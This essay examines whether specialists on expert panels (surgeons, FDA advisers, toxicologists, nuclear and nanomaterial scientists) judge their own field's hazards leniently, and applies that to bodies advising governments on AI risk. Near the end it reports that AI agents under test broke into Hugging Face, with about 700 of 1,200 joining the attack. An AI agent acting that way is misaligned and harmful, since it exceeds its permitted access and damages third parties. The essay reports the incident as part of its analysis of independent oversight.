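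None of the comparisons shows why practitioners gave higher ratings. Surgeons earn money by operating, but they have also seen patients recover. Those with good results may be right that the operation helps more people than an outsider would expect. Self-selection may also explain part of the difference.

Later trials can sometimes show whether a medical panel was right. Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, compared an expert panel's ratings of carotid surgery with later randomised trials. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 situations, which covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and refuted none. This is good evidence that expert panels can judge well before the best data are available. However, the trials left most of the operations untested, and the comparison does not show whether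 the surgeons' panel was wrong where its ratings were more generous.

Panels can also update their ratings. In the 1980s carotid surgery was controversial because nobody had proved that it worked. After trials of the surgery, Halm, Chassin and colleagues asked a new panel to rate 1,557 situations for *Revisiting the appropriateness of carotid endarterectomy*. By then the rate of surgery had doubled nationwide. Doctors who had favoured the operation in the 1980s could reasonably have claimed that the trials supported them, at least for some patients.

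For its 2015 panels on chronic back and neck pain, RAND also deliberately chose some clinicians and researchers who used manipulation or mobilisation in their practice and some who did not, according to *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness*.

### Radiologists and mammograms

Real panels show a similar pattern, though the evidence is thinner. Between January 2005 and June 2011, medical organisations issued at least 12 guidelines on whether women aged 40 to 49 with an average risk of breast cancer should have routine mammograms. The guidelines had 178 physician authors. Radiologists read mammograms, so on this question they were practitioners.

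| | Recommended routine screening | Did not recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist among the authors | 5 | 0 |
| No radiologist | 3 | 4 |

The odds of recommending routine screening were about six times as high for guidelines with a radiologist (odds ratio 6.05), but the result was not statistically significant (P = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 to infinity, with no upper limit because all five guidelines with a radiologist favoured screening. Overall, eight of the 12 guidelines favoured it. If the five had been picked at random from the 12, all of them would have been among those eight about 7% of the time. Doubling that figure, to allow for an equally unlikely result in the other direction, gives the reported P value.

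Primary care doctors made up 38% of authors on guidelines that recommended routine screening, compared with 90% on guidelines that did not (P = 0.01). Guidelines were also more likely to favour screening if their lead author had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease (P = 0.02).

The guidelines do not show that adding a radiologist changes a panel's conclusions. An organisation that already supports screening may be more likely to appoint radiologists, and one that represents family doctors will mostly appoint family doctors. The RAND comparisons are better evidence on this point because researchers assembled the panels and gave them the same task.

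### How FDA advisers vote

The FDA's drug committees provide far more votes than the guidelines do, but the available studies mostly concern financial interests. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the transcripts of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting adviser disclosed a financial conflict. Advisers recused themselves in about 1% of all attendances.

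The voting analysis covered 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. It compared members with and without conflicts of interest at the same meeting, so differences in drug quality could not explain the result. This comparison excluded unanimous votes and meetings where no member had a conflict, leaving only 11 meetings for assessing members with ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review.

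*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used much more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members who had ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. In the table, a figure above 1 means that members with the tie were more likely to vote for the drug.

| Member's financial tie | Lurie and colleagues, relative risk (95% interval) | Pham-Kanter, odds ratio |
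|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 1.49 for ties only to the sponsor (P = 0.03) |
| Sponsor and competitors | Not separated | 1.16 (P = 0.48) |
| Competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | No detectable lean |
| Any of these | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | Not given |

An odds ratio of 1.49 is a modest effect. If a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting for a drug, a similar member with a tie only to the sponsor would have about a 69% chance. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reports that Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, has put the difference for members with a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points.

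The type of tie mattered more. Members who served on an advisory board only for the sponsor had almost five times the odds of voting for its drug (odds ratio 4.97, P = 0.005). Paid speakers and shareholders also leaned towards the sponsor if they had no ties to its rivals, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016). Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its rivals were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties. Companies may choose advisers who already like their products, so the payments did not necessarily cause the votes.

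Lurie's result for competitors is odd, since a member with money in a rival company would presumably want the drug to fail. One of his explanations was that any tie to industry might indicate a generally favourable attitude to drugs, which would be closer to professional bias than to self-interest. But Pham-Kanter did not find the same pattern in her larger sample, so it may have been due to the small number of meetings in Lurie's.

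### Would removing members have changed the outcome?

Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest. The margin was less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and the same at four, but the outcome did not change at any meeting.

Much of the 31-to-eight count could come from arithmetic rather than bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, removing them reduces the margin from 12 to nine even though everyone agreed. Up to half of the votes in the various conflict categories were unanimously in favour of the drug. Comparing members at the same meeting is therefore a better test of bias, and the unchanged outcomes are a better measure of its practical importance.

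Lurie and colleagues nevertheless thought the bias was serious, arguing that nobody would tolerate a 10% bias in a jury. They described the figure as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug for each member with a conflict. That overstates the result, because the ratio applies to a member's vote rather than to the committee's decision. In testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024), Lurie called the relationship "small".

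Conflicts of interest may have changed the outcome of at least one meeting. In 2005 FDA advisers voted on three painkillers, called COX-2 inhibitors, that had raised safety concerns. Members who had received consulting fees from one or more of the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the first group's votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie's study did not include this meeting because it took place after the study period and the FDA did not class it as product-specific. This is a single case that newspapers had already picked out, so it is a poor guide to how often conflicts decide a vote.

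James Cooper and Joseph Golec of George Mason University looked for an outside standard for judging FDA advisory committee votes. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that committees with conflicted members recommended approval 70.0% of the time, and committees without them 69.1%. Committees whose conflicts favoured the drug recommended approval 80% of the time, but the FDA then approved 90% of the drugs in that group. Investors were also no more surprised by approval votes from conflicted committees than by those from other committees. Conflicted committees made up a majority of the sample but produced 42% of the surprising approvals.

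The FDA's decision is an imperfect standard for judging its advisers, because the agency hears their advice first. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that when the two disagree, the agency is more likely than the advisers to favour approval. A permissive committee could therefore look normal beside an even more permissive agency. Gaffney points out that the study did not track whether drugs later proved unsafe, which would be the more important test.

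### Newer evidence

Later studies have mostly found weaker links between members' ties and their votes, or none. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, examined 476 votes by the FDA's gastrointestinal drug committee between 1998 and 2018. Members with a tie to the sponsor had 1.18 times the odds of voting for approval, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.39. This result is not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out the odds ratio of 1.49 that Pham-Kanter found.

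There were also fewer ties to study. Khan and colleagues counted no ties to sponsors on that committee from 2006 onwards, and link the decline to stricter federal rules. If the rules remove the people with the strongest ties, a study of the remaining members will underestimate the effect ties would have without the rules. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this, because they do not know exactly how the FDA screens members. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) found that the agency had not finalised its guidance on deciding whether a member has a financial conflict, and did not publish how it made those decisions.

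*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) is the broadest summary, covering 18 studies. It describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed. The evidence on speakers at the meetings' public hearings was much clearer, since those with a financial conflict had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of other speakers of giving favourable testimony. Mass General Brigham researchers found a similar pattern in 1,481 testimonies from 2015 to 2023. Lurie and colleagues had earlier counted 47 cases in which a sponsor flew a speaker to a meeting.

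An agency that screens its members carefully but lets interested parties fill the speaking slots therefore addresses the smaller measured bias and leaves the larger one in place. The speeches may not change votes, since members know that these speakers are advocates. The speakers at the NSABB's bird-flu meeting were harder to discount because they came as technical experts.

Panel members who represent the public may also have industry ties, which can give them an interest in the result even though they come from outside the field. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives whose organisations receive money from drug companies than to its scientific members.

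A small Japanese study suggests that panel members with financial ties can be stricter than those without. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* reports the votes of 26 people who wrote a guideline on gout and high uric acid. On one question, two of the 18 members without ties favoured using drugs, and none of the eight with ties did. On another, the two groups voted almost identically.

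Researchers may soon learn less about current practice from these records, because the FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings in 2025, according to *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* notes that yes-or-no votes may not capture a member's uncertainty. Such votes could therefore miss small leanings that a nine-point scale would pick up.

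### From patients to pandemics

Panels on catastrophic hazards get much less feedback than medical panels do. If surgeons disagreed about whether an operation caused strokes in 3% or 6% of patients, the records of 1,000 operations would probably settle the question, since they would show about 30 strokes or about 60. If two virologists disagreed about whether a kind of experiment had a one in 1,000 or a one in 10,000 chance per laboratory per year of starting an epidemic, they would need about 3,300 laboratory-years without an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower estimate by 20 to one. Fifty laboratories would take 67 years to accumulate that record.

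Smaller accidents provide some information sooner. A panel can count infected workers and equipment failures, and AI developers can record near misses. But to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from those counts, the panel must also estimate how often a small accident would grow into a large one. Assumptions from the panelists' training can influence this step the most.

A lack of feedback also weakens the incentive to be accurate. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) models experts who each have a known leaning and are privately worse off if they report against it. Once the truth comes out, other people revise their opinion of each expert's ability. If everyone knows which expert has which conflict, they give less weight to a report that fits the conflict, but they also excuse the expert for it. The paper considers naming the expert behind each report while keeping the conflicts anonymous,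 so that everyone remains accountable for accuracy. That accountability depends on someone eventually verifying the answer. Most risky experiments end without an accident, so a panellist who underestimates the risk of a pandemic will usually retire with an intact reputation. A panellist who overestimates it may never be proved wrong, because a forbidden experiment produces no result.

Surgery and experiments that could start an epidemic also differ in who bears the harm. Patients can ask about an operation's risks and refuse it, and surgeons see the complications in their own patients. An epidemic would mostly harm people who had no say in the experiment, although laboratory workers might be infected first, which gives practitioners a personal reason for caution.

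Pham-Kanter's finding about members with several ties is less reassuring for panels on research hazards than for panels on drugs. An adviser who works for two competing drug companies has little reason to favour either one, because helping the first may hurt the second. A rule on gain-of-function research affects all the laboratories that do it in the same direction, so if a virologist has friends in ten of them, each friendship is a reason to oppose a strict rule. The COX-2 meeting was closer to this situation than an ordinary drug vote was, because it dealt with a whole class of drugs whose makers all wanted to keep selling them.

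The effect on a vote also depends on how many members have a stake in the work. At the median FDA committee meeting, about 13% of those attending had a reported conflict, or roughly two people on a panel of 13. Suppose each member would otherwise be equally likely to vote yes or no, everyone votes independently, and a stake multiplies a member's odds of voting yes by 1.49, Pham-Kanter's estimate. Two such members would raise the chance of a majority for yes from 50% to 54%, and ten would raise it to 71%. A bias too small to matter on a typical drug committee could therefore matter a good deal on a panel made up mostly of practitioners.

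Neither calculation shows that virologists or AI researchers share the bias of a drug company's advisers. Their stake is usually a career or a point of view rather than a consulting fee, so the RAND studies of medical specialty are probably a better guide than the FDA studies of financial ties. The RAND studies suggest that practitioners on a hazard panel would be more permissive than outsiders, but they can't show by how much, because rating an operation for a patient is too different from estimating the risk of a rare disaster.

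A government could use RAND's method to measure how much a panel's membership changes its advice, without waiting for a disaster. It could write short descriptions of several hundred possible experiments, give the same descriptions and evidence to several panels of practitioners and several panels of outsiders, and compare their ratings. The comparison would not show which panels were right.

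## Do practitioners always play down their own field's hazards?

Scientists who develop a technology usually see less danger in it than scientists who study its harmful effects. But AI specialists have often seen more danger in AI than skilled generalist forecasters have. Some professions also stand to gain work if a hazard is larger. Surveys show what individual experts think before a panel's discussion can influence them, although experts risk nothing by answering.

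### Toxicologists and their employers

Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology*, a short version of a 1992 article, reports how 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, answered questions about chemicals. Toxicologists in industry thought chemicals more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) compares the American figures on one question with answers from 312 British toxicologists, 36% of those who received the survey.

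| Share who agreed | Industry | Government | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in people (US) | 22% | 52.7% | 48.9% |
| The same statement (Britain) | 29.7% | 35.2% | 39.3% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a person's (Britain) | 51.7% | 50.0% | 36.9% |

In general, British industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did, but they trusted them less when the tests found cancer. Government toxicologists, who had no products to sell, showed a similar drop, so self-interest may not explain it. Academics also saw more danger than industry employees in alcohol and suntanning, which have little to do with most chemical companies. Part of the gap may come from gender, since women rated 27 of the 29 hazards riskier than men did and made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry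 employees.

Toxicologists as a whole saw less danger in chemicals than the public did, and they were better informed. About 91% of the British toxicologists correctly rejected the idea that a person exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer some day, compared with fewer than half of the Portland residents.

But the toxicologists disagreed with one another despite their knowledge. Slovic and colleagues showed them results from four rodent studies of one chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight of the 312 toxicologists matched all four verdicts of the US government panel that had reviewed the studies. In *Intuitive toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995) found that the technical judgements of toxicologists in Canada varied with their employer, gender and general outlook on society.

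Most of the British toxicologists also held a view that favoured industry, with 85.5% agreeing that animal studies overestimate the danger to people because some effects occur only at high doses. Only 37% of the respondents worked mainly in industry, so at least three-quarters of the others must have agreed too. The view may be correct, but a panel of toxicologists would probably have leaned this way even if it had excluded everyone with an industry salary.

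### Nuclear waste and radiation

Scientists' views of nuclear power also varied by discipline and employer. In a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, found that life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more danger than business consultants and scientists at federal organisations or private laboratories. Physicists and engineers had closer ties to the nuclear industry, but life scientists also saw more environmental risk overall, so their view of nuclear waste may have reflected a more general attitude.

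A later survey, reported in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006), compared 872 staff of four national laboratories with 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has often raised safety concerns about nuclear power. All had at least a master's degree. Respondents said which of three models of how radiation causes cancer they believed, and which the government should assume when setting safety standards. In the threshold model, doses below a certain level do almost no harm. In the linear model, harm is proportional to the dose, however small. In the supralinear model, low doses do disproportionately more harm.

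| Model | Most likely correct: laboratories | Most likely correct: UCS | For safety standards: laboratories | For safety standards: UCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70.2% | 47.7% | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Linear | 12.0% | 21.1% | 43.2% | 36.2% |
| Supralinear | 2.6% | 9.8% | 17.2% | 35.7% |
| Don't know | 15.2% | 21.4% | 12.1% | 12.3% |

The laboratory scientists thought low doses were less dangerous than the UCS members did, but many still chose a standard that assumed more danger than they thought likely. Excluding "don't know" answers, 53% of them did so, as did 50% of the UCS members. Fewer than 1% of either group chose a standard that assumed less danger. In the published version of the study, *Reconciling Scientists' Beliefs about Radiation Risks and Social Norms*, Silva, Jenkins-Smith and Barke (2007) concluded that this caution was pervasive on both sides of the nuclear debate.

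Scientists who estimate that a hazard is low may therefore still advise caution. If a government asked the laboratory scientists only which model was most likely to be correct, and based its rules on their answer, the rules would be looser than many of them would recommend.

The laboratory scientists still wanted looser standards than the UCS members did. Barke and colleagues acknowledged that the survey differed from real advice, but thought that scientists in advisory posts might stick more closely to the evidence. On a real panel, a cautious recommendation might also restrict a member's own work. The gap between the groups cannot show how working at a national laboratory affects a person's judgement, because UCS members had chosen to join a group with known views on nuclear safety.

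### Developers and toxicologists of nanomaterials

Maria Powell's 2007 study drew on interviews with 20 scientists. Those who developed nanomaterials (substances engineered at the scale of atoms and molecules) generally saw little or no risk, while toxicologists and public health scientists thought there might be new risks, according to Johansson and Boholm's *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (2017). *The larger world of nano*, in Physics Today, reports that the physicists and chemists were frustrated that people treated nanotechnology as new and therefore risky when it had existed for years.

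In *Scientists versus Regulators*, Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in a much larger survey of 180 developers, 121 scientists who studied health and environmental effects, and 103 government scientists and regulators. Of the developers, 61% thought the benefits of nanotechnology greatly outweighed its risks, compared with 44% of the effects researchers and 28% of the regulators. The regulators were also the most likely to say they didn't know (23%, compared with 11% of developers). Developers gave the lowest average risk rating to each of 14 uses and situations, such as cosmetics and factory emissions, but all three groups ranked the 14 in a similar order. On a combined index of the ratings, developers and regulators differed by about half a standard deviation.

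The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant once Beaudrie and colleagues accounted for gender, education, discipline and employer. Group membership alone explained 4% of the variation in risk ratings. The full model explained 39%, and its best predictor was how risky a person thought ten other technologies were, including vaccines and nuclear power.

This does not rule out an effect of the work itself. About 85% of the developers were purely physical scientists, compared with 14% of the effects researchers, so the effects of discipline and job are hard to separate. If years of developing new materials make someone less cautious in general, adjusting for caution will also hide part of the job's effect. Only 16% of the developers who received the survey answered it, about half the rate in the other two groups.

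Johansson spent two years among researchers in Sweden and California and interviewed 74 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists. Both groups had the same laboratory safety norms. The nanoscientists spoke of their materials with affection and emphasised what they might make possible, while the toxicologists emphasised how unpredictable the materials were. In the nanoscientists' cleanrooms, people cover themselves to protect the experiment from dirt. After years of protecting materials this way, researchers may find it harder to imagine that the materials could harm people.

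### Specialists who see more danger

Specialists are sometimes more worried than outsiders. *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies* cites an early study in which nanotechnology experts worried more than the public about the risks of nanomaterials. The contrast is larger for AI. Hadshar reports that the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave much lower chances of catastrophe than the experts did.

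*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a separate project, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because the institute had picked people who disagreed, this is not the typical gap between specialists and generalists.

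The 2022 forecasts predate most of the AI systems now in use, and newer surveys show more agreement on some questions. In May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters both thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Such an event could be much less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the two groups may still disagree about the worst outcomes.

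Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do on at least one measure. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. A generalist can therefore expect rapid progress in AI without worrying more than specialists do about catastrophe.

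AI experts also disagree with the leaders of AI companies. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Such warnings can attract investors, who will pay more for a technology they expect to be powerful soon, but they can also invite regulation. The leaders may simply know more, since they see systems before the public does.

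The motives of AI firms' employees are easier to infer. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. Slower development could reduce the value of their shares, so they had a financial reason not to sign. But the signatories may not represent their colleagues, and asking for such tools is different from asking their own employer to stop. An engineer who expects rivals to carry on might oppose a pause by one company but support a limit on all of them.

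In asteroid research, some specialists stood to gain from a larger hazard. In 1992, soon after the Cold War ended, Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, hosted a workshop on intercepting asteroids heading for Earth. A serious asteroid threat would have given weapons scientists a new use for their skills. Felicity Mellor argued in a 2007 study that asteroid scientists, by promoting the threat of an impact, had helped make weapons in space seem legitimate. These motives do not show that the specialists overestimated the hazard, since astronomers can check how often impacts occur by counting craters and tracking asteroids. The weapons scientists' interests could have had more influence on judgements about how urgently the world needed a defence and whether it should be nuclear.

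### Work, money, knowledge and selection

Finding a hazard can create work for a profession or take it away. The table compares that incentive with what several groups said about the hazard.

| Specialists | Likely effect of a larger hazard on their work | Comparison group | Danger they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry toxicologists | Limits on their employers' products | Academic toxicologists | Less |
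| Developers of nanomaterials | Limits on their materials | Toxicologists and regulators | Less |
| Toxicologists of nanomaterials | More studies to do | Developers | More |
| AI experts in the 2026 survey of major risks | More safety research, but perhaps limits on development | Superforecasters | Both thought major harm more likely than not |
| Toxicologists as a whole | More chemicals to test | The public | Less |

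The incentive fits the first three groups but not toxicologists as a whole, who would presumably have more work if people feared chemicals more. No clear prediction about AI experts follows from it, because some of them build AI systems and others study the dangers. Among toxicologists in the British survey, those who often worked with animal tests were slightly more likely to see strong evidence of cancer in the four rodent studies. The correlation was only 0.16, accounting for less than 3% of the variation, but it suggests that confidence in their own methods can lead specialists to see more danger.

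Funding plausibly explains why toxicologists in industry and universities disagree, and Barke and Jenkins-Smith found differences by employer that did not depend on discipline. Funding does not explain why industry toxicologists were less worried about suntanning. Knowledge explains much of the gap between toxicologists and the public, but less of the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters, because the specialists know more about the systems while superforecasters have more practice at judging how likely an event is.

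Self-selection may account for part of every gap. It can also raise the level of worry in a field, since people may choose to study AI's risks because they already fear AI. None of these surveys followed the same people before and after they entered a field, so they can't show whether the work changed anyone's mind. Researchers could find out by questioning students before they specialise and again ten years later.

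Estimates of the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic by experts' discipline are hard to find. The nanotechnology surveys suggest that virologists who enhance pathogens would give lower estimates than biosafety specialists, because a finding of danger could stop the virologists' experiments and create work for the biosafety specialists. Estimates from virologists who track natural outbreaks are harder to predict, because these virologists could use the results of the experiments but would also suffer if an accident discredited the field. A survey should ask each group both how likely such a pandemic is and what probability the rules should assume, because the radiation scientists often gave different answers to the two questions.

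## Who advises governments on the hazards of AI?

Governments hear about the dangers of AI from company executives, their own testing institutes, appointed scientific panels and private evaluators. Many of these advisers have some tie to AI developers. A few companies own the most capable models, so even a government institute usually needs a company's cooperation to test one before release. Many members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) depended on a government funder, but AI experts may depend directly on the companies whose products they assess.

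### Company leaders

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public, private sectors*, the board was to help operators of power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure use AI responsibly and prepare for AI-related disruptions. Its members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and a civil rights lawyer, according to Federal News Network.

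Ten of the board's 22 members ran technology companies. Practitioners had a majority only if you also count executives of other companies the advice would affect, such as Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. The department consulted the board on an entirely voluntary framework that it published in November 2024. Executives would presumably prefer voluntary measures, but a board of AI developers' critics might have produced them too, because the department had little power to regulate the developers.

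The board lasted less than a year. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. In March the department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board itself and several others under an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy.

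No American board has directly replaced it. The closest is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which can have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names the first 13, with David Sacks and Michael Kratsios as co-chairs. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counted 12 technology executives and one university researcher among the 13.

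Seven of the council's 13 members founded or help to run companies that make AI models or supply the chips, servers and data centres behind them: Sergey Brin, Safra Catz, Michael Dell, Larry Ellison, Jensen Huang, Lisa Su and Mark Zuckerberg. An eighth, Marc Andreessen, invests in AI companies. Practitioners are therefore a majority of the council, even without counting its executives from fields such as nuclear power and fusion.

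These eight don't all want the same thing. Trump left Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing AI companies, off the council (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). Members could agree to oppose a rule that would burden every developer, but some might welcome one that mainly burdened a rival who isn't on the council.

The White House asked the council for advice on strengthening American leadership in science and technology, which is a different job from assessing hazards. A council with that assignment might spend little time on accidents even if half its members were safety researchers.

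### Government testing institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a taxpayer-funded part of a government department. Early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. People who have helped to build AI models know where to look for faults. They may also have friends at the companies they left, or hope to return to the industry for a salary that the civil service can't match.

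The American institute began at about the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including the large developers, to help with its guidelines. That August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also told it to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. That job gives it a reason to be lenient with American developers, whatever its staff think.

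Both institutes have relied largely on voluntary access. A company that disliked a report could cooperate less the next time, for instance by sharing the model a week before release instead of a month. It would not have to make a threat, since staff who want to test the next model would already know the risk. But developers also need the institutes, because government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, and a company that shut them out might encourage legislators to make testing compulsory.

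### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has the strictest published rule on company ties. Its AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced the panel's 60 members, who serve two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It says most are academics and the others work for research groups, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector.

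The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires an expert to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during the term. The sentence ends with the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity", and if those words limit the ban, the Commission could accept an expert whose contract with a developer seemed harmless. Applicants faced a stricter version, because the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) omits those words and applies the ban from the date of application.

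An earlier draft of the regulation made the absence of conflicts of interest a selection criterion, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, praised in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). LexisNexis reports that the final regulation narrowed this to independence from AI providers. Other interests do not automatically disqualify an expert, but members must declare them publicly, and the Act requires the AI Office to manage and prevent conflicts.

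The ban covers the expert's own job and contracts. An academic whose laboratory takes a developer's money can apparently still serve, but must declare any support the laboratory received in the past five years. Members must also declare jobs, consulting and advisory posts from the same period, and current shareholdings above a set amount.

Several members have ties that the ban does not cover. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both worked at OpenAI within the past five years. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, another outside evaluator. These ties don't show whether a member favours AI companies. Hilton, for example, signed a 2024 open letter asking AI companies to let current and former employees criticise them publicly.

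Unlike the NSABB, the panel can set some of its own agenda. Its members can decide for themselves to prepare a formal warning that a model poses a risk across the EU, and they can send it to the AI Office if at least 31 of the 60 support it. The Commission controls much of the rest. It appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, picks the members who work on each task, and provides the staff through the AI Office and its own research centre. If a third of the panel agrees, members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse.

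### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests "that may affect impartiality or independence", and to keep the disclosure current once appointed. It bars UN employees from the panel but not employees of AI companies. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution encourages companies, among others, to help pay for the panel's work. It requires these contributions to be public but does not require the UN to publish members' disclosures.

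At least four of the UN panel's 40 members work for companies that develop AI. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* mentions Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, and Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which builds its own AI models. The EU's rule would exclude all four.

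The United Nations nevertheless describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". This can be true only in the sense that they serve in a personal capacity and nobody is supposed to instruct them. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists their personal capacity and the disclosure rule as the safeguards of impartiality. It adds that UN staff do not direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings do not need UN approval.

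Governments paid little attention to company ties when they appointed the UN's AI panel in February 2026, by 117 votes to two. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the UN's account of the debate, records only one complaint about a particular member's conflict of interest, which Ukraine made about the Russian nominee's work for a state-owned bank. The United States voted against the appointments because it thought the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

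### Outside evaluators and auditors

METR, an American non-profit, measures what AI systems can do on their own. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's review, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The finding was embarrassing for OpenAI, but METR could hardly have made it without OpenAI's records. An evaluator that relies on a company for evidence may not know what is missing, even if it is free to write what it likes.

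In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could see unfinished models and watch how staff respond to warnings. They would also spend their days with the people they assess, and would presumably need the company's permission to publish anything confidential. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

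An audit law like the one Illinois has passed makes it harder for a company to abandon audits when they become inconvenient. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself and charging the companies a fee.

| Body | Who chooses the people | Who pays | Where its evidence comes from |
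|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | Government | Taxpayers | Largely voluntary access to models |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | European Commission | Members' own work, hearings, and information the Commission can demand from developers |
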